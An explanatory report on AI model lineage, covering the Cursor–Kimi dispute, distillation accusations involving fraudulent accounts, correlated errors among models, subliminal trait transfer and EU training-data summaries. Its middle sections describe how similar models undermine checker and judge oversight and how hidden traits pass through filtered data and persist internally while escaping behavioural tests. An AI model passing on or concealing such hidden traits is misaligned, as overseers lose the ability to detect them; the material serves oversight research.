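In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

A developer known as Fynn found this out within hours, without comparing any weights or outputs. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that records messages on their way to a server, and found the model's identifier in plain text. A company could in principle leave an old identifier in place after changing the model behind it, but in this case both companies confirmed the connection. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Kimi K2.5 provides the foundation and that Cursor used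 it under an authorised commercial partnership.

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the base, with Cursor's own training accounting for the rest (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. Composer is still descended from Kimi, and the compute split doesn't show how much of its ability came from Kimi. With that much later training, a comparison of replies might have missed the connection, since Bruckner found that heavy later training can hide a model's origins. Cursor had not published Composer's weights, so outsiders could not run the better tests.

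One sentence in the launch announcement would have prevented the dispute. Cursor has since been more open. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the company published its recipe for Composer 2, which was to take Kimi's weights, continue pretraining on a large collection of code, and then apply reinforcement learning. Cursor followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5 but has not disclosed the additional training data.

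### Accusations of distillation

The largest group of disputes concerns distillation, which leaves no matching weights to find. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's replies to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models, but says these companies broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

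AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* lists more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Even 150,000 would be enough for useful fine-tuning, since Hugging Face used only 64,000 prompts in the last stage of training Zephyr. But a developer could generate that many requests just by testing a rival's model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running it ten times takes about 140,000 requests.

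The content of the requests is therefore more informative than their number. Anthropic says DeepSeek sent requests meant to draw out Claude's reasoning, which would be valuable as training material. Anthropic and whoever sent the requests can read them, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description.

Even complete logs would show only what each account asked and what Claude replied. Linking an account to a company takes further evidence, particularly when the requests come through commercial proxy services, as AI Productivity says these did. The logs also don't show what happened to the replies afterwards. To show distillation, an accuser has to establish that the company trained a model on those replies, and showing that the distillation mattered requires evidence that it improved the model.

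The accusations nevertheless multiplied during the year:

- By April OpenAI had made similar claims, and the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).
- In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, in a letter seen by Reuters (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).
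- In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's leading model (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)).
- On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, named six Chinese companies and said that they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)).
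- On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes reports in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

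Accusations from several independent sources make it more likely that some distillation took place, although the American companies and agencies share an interest in the conclusion and may have shared information. The accusations are less convincing as an explanation of the Chinese models' quality. When the White House official made the claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The published figures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*).

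China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' claims the day after they appeared. It called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). This doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts, because a company can use a neutral technique on material it had no permission to take.

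American developers have faced the same accusation. In September the Chinese robotics start-up JoyIn said that OpenAI had distilled its systems for GPT-6 Astra and copied the look of its website. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) reports that JoyIn had begun preparing a lawsuit. The claim is unproven, but OpenAI has disclosed so little about its synthetic data that an outsider would struggle to rule it out.

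A different allegation may be easier to investigate. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that China's internet regulator is examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' prompts to Claude. The inquiry followed a 154-page report by Anthropic. If a service forwards a request to Claude, the user may receive Claude's own reply, and methods like Bruckner's can sometimes detect when one model is answering under another's name. A regulator with access to the companies' servers could also look for forwarded requests directly.

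### How the disputes compare

| Dispute | Main evidence | Who could check it | Outcome | What would have settled it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu and Qwen | Statistics of the weights; a copyright notice | Anyone | Unresolved | A matching test, or early checkpoints |
| Solar and GLM | LayerNorm weights | Anyone | The accuser apologised | A comparison with known unrelated models |
| Naver and Qwen | Encoder weights | Anyone | Naver confirmed it and lost its place | A list of components and their sources |
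| Composer 2 and Kimi | An identifier in network traffic | Users of the product | Both companies confirmed it | The base model's name in the announcement |
| Distillation from Claude and OpenAI's models | Account logs | Mainly the accusers | Unresolved | A record of who or what wrote the training data |

The disputes about descent were easier to settle than those about distillation, but public weights alone were not enough. The Pangu dispute remains open even though anyone could have examined both models. Upstage, Naver and Cursor settled theirs by supplying information that only they had. Upstage had a strong reason to do so quickly because a government evaluation was days away.

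A Chinese developer accused by an American rival has less to gain from opening its training records, and doing so would reveal valuable methods. The accuser also has reasons for caution, because publishing detailed logs could expose customers' data and show future offenders how it catches them. The evidence is therefore split between two companies that don't trust each other. Someone with access to both sets of records could search the accused company's training data for the exact replies in the accuser's logs. Long matching passages would be much stronger evidence than anything either side has published.

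## Whether lineage predicts shared behaviour and shared mistakes

The companies in these disputes wanted to know who had copied whom. People who buy, use or regulate models more often want to know whether two models will behave alike, and especially whether they will get the same questions wrong. Lineage is useful to them only as far as it predicts this.

### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose a hospital has one model summarise patients' records and another check the summaries, and each model gets 10 cases in 100 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about one case in 100, so the checker could catch about nine of the first model's ten errors. If they always make the same mistakes, the checker will catch none.

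The benefit of majority voting among models also depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time when their mistakes are independent and 20% when they coincide. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, a majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, provided the voters are independent and better than chance.

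Language models' mistakes are far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%). If models with the same individual error rates had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent.

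A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the models' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. People disagree on some of the questions, but on the 179 where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

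Knowing which company made each model would have helped little in predicting shared errors. Errors correlated at about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, only two of the 36 pairs came from a single company, so this is weak evidence about model families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for online shopping, reports a wider gap among 21 judges, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Some of those judges appear to be the same model with a different prompt, which would raise the within-family figure. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

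### Mistakes shared across companies

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's, Helm. When both models were wrong on Helm, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

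The researchers then estimated what raises this rate. In percentage points, their estimates come to:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both models from the same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Both with the same architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both more accurate than average, by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.5 |

The models on Hugging Face's leaderboard are open, and many are probably derivatives of one another, so the effects of shared lineage are more likely to appear there. On Helm, which includes many commercial models, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same maker. Neither company nor architecture measures lineage directly, since unrelated models can share both.

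Two accurate models agree on many questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Take two models that each score 80% on questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347 = 0.42. (The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just its top choice.)

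Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Comparing across developers excludes most derivatives, but it would not exclude a model that one developer distilled from another's.

Some of the agreement may not reflect a shared flaw. A question can have one especially tempting wrong option. If the official answer is wrong, good models will also agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction, so even good forecasters who worked separately would have correlated errors.

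Similarity also biases models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1-70B. But Llama 3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The bias also extended beyond model families, with all nine judges giving higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

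Shared judgments can also leave some job applicants without any interviews. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. If the rankings were independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have suited none of the jobs. The share was only slightly higher when all the models came from one company.

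### A distance based on compression

If a model's maker is a poor guide to its mistakes, a buyer may do better to compare what the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, do this with file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. Writing C for compressed length, the distance between replies *x* and *y* is

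(C(*xy*) − the smaller of C(*x*) and C(*y*)) / (the larger of C(*x*) and C(*y*)).

If the replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 750 bytes together, the distance is (750 − 400) / 500 = 0.70. If they shared more patterns and compressed to 600 bytes together, the distance would be 0.40.

This distance also depends on how long the replies are and which characters they contain. To remove that influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every reply 20 times, measured the distances between the shuffled replies, and used those distances to predict the real ones. Their diversity score is the real distance minus the predicted one. For example, Granite and Hermes had almost the same raw distance (0.675) as GPT-5.6 and Grok (0.678). But the first pair scored −0.047, meaning their replies were more alike than predicted from their length and characters, while the second scored +0.013.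 The score describes regularities in the text, but can't show what inside the models produced them.

Tieman and Markou collected about 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They also tested the models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at every question, and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They corrected this figure for chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely each question's wrong answers were.

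Pairs of models with higher diversity scores shared fewer wrong answers when the models' accuracy and how much their replies differed in meaning were held fixed. The partial correlation between diversity score and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on every benchmark, though on six of them the benchmark's own interval included zero.

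The relationship is consistent but weak. Squaring the correlation suggests that the score accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank on shared errors. The result also depends on how meaning is measured. With two stronger programs for comparing meaning, the average correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. A refined score, which removes each model's typical distance from all the others, was more stable, with correlations of about −0.25 to −0.28 across all three programs.

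Even a weak relationship between pairs can help someone choosing among many models. Tieman and Markou considered all 501,942 possible panels of five models, picked the 200 most diverse using only the open-ended replies, and compared them with other panels of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the diverse panels gave 72.4 correct and 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 71.6 correct and 12.7 wrong for the others.

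The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but about a third of the total reduction came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. On the other nine, the reduction averaged about 0.9 per 100. The benefit also depended on the voting rule. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers mainly because they answered fewer questions.

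### The comparison with PhyloLM

Tieman and Markou also tested distances from PhyloLM, which estimates family trees from how models continue short passages. They could run it on only 30 of their models because the other eight were no longer available. PhyloLM's distance did not detectably predict shared wrong answers once they held the compression-based distance fixed (partial correlation +0.026, interval −0.026 to +0.079). It did no better when they held only accuracy fixed (+0.017).

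Lineage may still predict shared mistakes. PhyloLM only estimates lineage, and it works badly through chat services, which were the only access Tieman and Markou had. When they reran the method with different prompts, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of only 0.60, although the models' relationships had not changed. The 38 models also came from 20 providers, so probably few of the pairs were closely related.

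Another result hints that lineage does matter. With each model's typical level removed from both the distances and the shared errors, models that were further apart by PhyloLM's measure shared slightly fewer wrong answers (−0.086, interval −0.157 to −0.016). This relationship largely vanished once the compression-based score was held fixed. But if related models fail together because they produce text in the same way, holding that similarity fixed would hide the effect of lineage.

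A direct test would take models with documented histories and similar accuracy, and compare how often parents and children, siblings, and unrelated models make the same mistakes. The limited evidence on close relatives suggests a strong effect. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, a Llama 3.2 model that handles images and the Llama 3.1 language model it apparently derives from chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. Stemma, the multiple-choice test, works because a fine-tuned model keeps many of its parent's unusual wrong answers.

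Shared mistakes can point to a relationship between models that nobody has announced. On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions and chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. The models could be related, but the overlap could also have another explanation, such as a mix-up in the leaderboard's records.

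Close descent is therefore good evidence that two models will share mistakes, but we can't safely assume that models with no known relationship won't.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Lineage can also affect which traits a model picks up from another model's outputs. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from outputs seemingly unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' original experiment. A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any reference to owls. A student fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls.

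In the original experiments, the student picked up the teacher's traits mainly when both had started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If the teacher and student have the same starting weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher on any text moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. Training on the teacher's numbers can therefore also pass on its preference for owls.

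Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. The student learned a shift very similar to the teacher's, and undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the new preference. Different models represent the same idea with different shifts, which would explain why the trait usually doesn't pass between them.

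A shared base turns out to be helpful but not essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used versions of Pythia whose makers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the training data separately. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted those that ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student:

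| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Typical (median) gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

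In every row, far more students succeeded than expected by chance, but the gains were much larger when both models came from the same pretrained weights. The difference was smaller for OLMo models, where the typical gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points for models that differed in starting weights, data or both.

Ordinary text may carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. The researchers selected examples that favoured a hidden trait without stating it, and the trait passed to four models unrelated to the one used for the selection.

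Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, the usual way of fine-tuning with a small adapter. In the paper's experiments, training all the weights eliminated the effect, and changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, weakened or eliminated it. For instance, one Qwen student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

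Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so adapters are not strictly necessary. The effect also depends on the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

### A trait passed down ten generations

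Developers increasingly train models on the outputs of models that learned from other models. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait survives such a chain. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had each one write 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and kept only those containing just digits and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the remaining sequences, had it write numbers for the next copy, and continued for ten generations. All the models in a chain therefore descended from the same base, and each also learned from its predecessor by distillation.

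The researchers asked every model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The owl-loving teachers mentioned owls in every reply. Averaged over three chains, the rate fell to 55.6% after one step and to 21.1% (38 of 180 replies) by the tenth generation, so it dropped more in the first step than in the next nine combined. The original Qwen never mentioned owls in 300 replies.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted towards that of the owl-loving teachers. In the tenth generation, the shift was still between 47% and 58% of the teacher's, depending on the layer. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but the internal shift remained on every question. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original Qwen made it mention owls in 19% of its replies, even without the system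 prompt. A test of behaviour alone would have missed a trait that could still affect what a model wrote.

The study was small. It followed three successful chains, and the researchers chose two of them because an unusually large share of their teachers' sequences passed the filter. In another chain the trait died out because the teacher mostly replied in words and the filter left little to train on. The study tested one harmless trait in one base model, using adapters throughout, and ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish. Mixing one model's outputs with data from many other sources might also dilute the effect.

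### Which uses need lineage

A buyer choosing a checker or a panel of judges mostly needs to measure behaviour. The hospital could run several models on a few hundred past cases with known answers and count the mistakes they share. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 questions. Without known answers, comparing the models' ordinary replies is a weaker guide. Asking about lineage first is still sensible, because a model and its fine-tuned version are poor checkers of each other. But a rule requiring the two models to come from different companies would protect patients less than it appears to.

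A developer that trains a model on another model's outputs needs to know how the two models are related. Filtering the outputs may not remove every unwanted trait, and the risk of passing one on is probably greatest when both models come from the same base model.

Investigators also need to know lineage when they find a serious fault in a model and have to decide which others to examine. The obvious candidates are models built from its weights and models trained on its outputs. Testing these models for the fault may not be enough, because it could be as hard to see as the owl preference was without its system prompt. Comparing weights would identify only the models built from the original's weights, so investigators would also need records of whose outputs each developer used.

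Disputes over licences and ownership depend on lineage by definition, even when a model no longer behaves like the one it came from.

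## What disclosure laws require and what they have produced

The European Union and California now require developers to publish information about how they trained their models. California's law applies only to data, while developers covered by the EU's rules must also give some information about which earlier models theirs descend from or were distilled from.

### The European Union's public summary

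Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include all the well-known language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what they trained each model on. They must use a standard form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline".

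Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the form's three parts. First, the developer identifies the model and gives a rough amount for each kind of data. Second, it lists its sources under six headings: public datasets, private datasets, material it crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and anything else. Third, it explains how it respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content. The summary's stated aim is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so the Act calls for a broad summary rather than a technical one, and the form was not designed to explain why one model is better than another.

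Two fields in the European Commission's (2025) summary template concern lineage. Under "Model dependencies", the Commission tells developers that have modified a general-purpose model already on the EU market to name that model and link to its summary. Under "Synthetic data", it tells developers to name the models on the market that generated synthetic data for them and to give "information about" any other models that did so.

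The dependencies field has a large gap because it covers only models already on the market. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model, never releases it, and makes two products by fine-tuning it in different ways. The products are siblings, but the developer could truthfully report no dependencies for either.

Developers also report amounts of data only very roughly. For text, they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range. The form has no field for the proportions of the data mixture, the compute used or the rewards in reinforcement learning. It requires more detail about websites. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers that take data from the web must publish a list of the sites that supplied the most.

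Article 53 also requires a much fuller record, which stays confidential. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that developers must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the sources and filtering of the data, and the compute and energy used. This is a version of the confidential disclosure described earlier, combined with a short public summary. Most developers of open-source models are exempt from keeping the private record but still have to publish the summary.

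### When a modified model needs its own summary

Someone who modifies another developer's model can become the "provider" of a new one, with duties of their own. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) notes that the guidelines are helpful but not binding. The new provider has to document only the modification.

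By Cursor's account, its own training of Composer 2 used about three times as much compute as the Kimi base model, or about nine times this threshold. If Cursor offered Composer 2 in the EU and Kimi K2.5 was already on the market there, Cursor would have had to name Kimi in its summary, so outsiders could have learned of the link without intercepting Cursor's network traffic.

The threshold depends on the original model's compute, which many developers keep secret. The guidelines therefore include a fallback threshold for modifiers who can't find or estimate that figure. The fallback is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable.

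Most derivatives fall far below either figure. NeuralHermes took about an hour on one A100 chip, which can perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/30,000 of the amount that would require a summary. In principle, a reader could trace a family of models by following the link from each summary to its parent's, but only until they reached a lightly modified model, which would not need a summary. The rule was probably not meant for hobbyists, and a stricter one would burden them heavily, but the current rule adds no documentation for most of the models on Hugging Face.

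### Compliance before and after August 2026

The duty to publish summaries took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect.

Large developers mostly waited to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of the training data, much like those for earlier models. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

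Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026, and many summaries appeared shortly before then. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model went on sale in the EU. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July, also more than seven months late. By contrast, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release. The timing is good evidence that the prospect of penalties prompted companies to publish, since the legal duty had not changed.

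The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the researchers behind the January count work, has continued the count. Its total on 7 August was 39 public summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its latest total, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80, and it found no summary for another 46 models that seem to need one. The lab adds that the AI Office is investigating compliance and that companies could face fines.

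Some of the 46 may have summaries that the lab missed, because developers often put them in obscure places. The lab found several by accident, and found OpenAI's through a general help page on the AI Act. Four of IBM's Granite 4 models are listed as lacking summaries, although IBM has the highest score ever recorded on the voluntary transparency index. A company's record of voluntary disclosure evidently does not reliably predict whether it will make a particular disclosure.

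The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using 242 questions. The highest grades went to small developers and public projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. No summary from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI received more than a C+ on either measure. The grades mainly reflect how well a summary would help someone enforce their rights, so they are a poor guide to what it reveals about lineage. For example, OpenAI names some of the models that generated GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data and Anthropic names none for Claude Opus 5, yet both summaries got a D+ for usefulness.

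### Five published summaries

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a model released six weeks later. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in one document. SpacexAI, called xAI until the summer of 2026, published a *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) that also covers the later Grok 4.6. The fifth summary, from Nvidia, covers Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL, one of the company's open-weight Nemotron models, which handles text, images and video.

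All five developers used synthetic data. The last column shows which models they say generated it:

| Model | Main sources | Text | Base model | Models that generated synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Common Crawl, other public datasets, its own crawler, licensed data, users, physical texts it acquired | Over 10 trillion tokens | "Not applicable" | Unnamed language, vision and speech models, some of them unreleased Anthropic models |
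| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Common Crawl, other public datasets, its own crawler, partners, users, paid professionals | Over 10 trillion tokens | None | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6; unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Gemini 3 Pro family (Google) | Unnamed public and private datasets, its own crawlers, users, staff | Over 10 trillion tokens | None for Gemini 3 Pro, which is the base for the rest | "Gemini 3 family"; possibly unnamed internal models |
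| Grok 4.6 (SpacexAI) | Public web, posts on X, licensed data, users, Cursor workflow data | Over 10 trillion tokens | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.3; other unnamed models |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL (Nvidia) | Named public datasets, web crawling, private invoice documents | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 and five named Qwen models |

(The figure for Gemini comes from *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a dataset compiled from the published summaries.)

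The two companies' disclosures reveal little about why Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ. Both developers used Common Crawl, more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Only OpenAI used audio and video. Anthropic bought or otherwise acquired physical texts, and its crawler collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. None of this would explain why one model is better at mathematics or more likely to admit a mistake. Such differences probably come from the proportions of different kinds of data, the filtering and the later stages of training, which the form doesn't cover in detail.

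Developers sometimes describe quite different models in the same words. OpenAI and xAI describe the languages in their data with an identical 19-word sentence that includes "multilingual" and "strong English coverage". Their descriptions of the websites they crawled are almost as close, listing technical repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals" in nearly the same order. xAI's version appeared in July in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The companies' lawyers may simply have read each other's work, but the overlap shows how little outsiders can learn about a particular model from such descriptions.

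Even summaries from one company are hard to tell apart. OpenAI also published *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). Apart from names and dates, its three summaries differ notably only in the amount of video, which moved up one band after GPT-5.2, and in the models that generated the synthetic data.

OpenAI says that crawling began in about 2018 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but for GPT-6 Astra it gives March 2013, before the company existed. The summary includes no explanation for the change, but OpenAI may have bought or reused somebody else's crawl.

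The lab noticed two other omissions that make models harder to compare. Common Crawl releases its archive in dated versions, but most developers that use it don't say which versions they used. As of August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, even though the form calls for them. With a list of sites and versions, researchers could have estimated how much training text two models shared. That would help them judge whether similar outputs came from shared data or from descent, which was the main difficulty in estimating lineage from replies.

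### What the summaries reveal about lineage

The summaries are considerably more informative about how models are related. In the 2025 transparency index, OpenAI named neither the models that o3 derived from nor those that wrote its synthetic data. A reader can now put together part of a distillation history from OpenAI's three summaries:

- GPT-5.2 learned from GPT-5, the o-series and the GPT-4 family.
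- GPT-5.5 learned from GPT-5.4.
- GPT-6 Astra learned from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

OpenAI introduces all three lists with "including", so they may be incomplete. It also used unnamed third-party models for all three. Outsiders therefore still can't rule out an accusation like JoyIn's, that OpenAI had distilled JoyIn's systems.

Whether the models descend from one another is less clear. OpenAI declares that none of the three is "a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". If "prior model" means one already on the market, as it does in the official instructions, two of the three could still have started from the same unreleased weights. Anthropic's answer, "Not applicable", leaves the same possibility open. Anthropic also names no teacher model, although the form asks developers to specify any that are on the market. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) criticises this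 omission.

Google's summary gives more detail about how its models are related. It lists seven later models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as based on Gemini 3 Pro. But "based on" could mean fine-tuning, distillation into a smaller model, or both. The entry for synthetic data is circular because it names the Gemini 3 family as a source of data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, so a reader can't tell which models generated training data for which. The lab similarly complains that Google uses one document for models that may have been trained differently.

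xAI is clearer about descent than the other developers of closed models. It says that it made Grok 4.6 from the Grok 4.5 checkpoint by further fine-tuning, partly on anonymised records of people's work in Cursor. Its summary also improved between versions. In July, xAI said only that "Grok" had generated synthetic data, and in August it named Grok 4.3. It also changed "social media posts" to posts on X.

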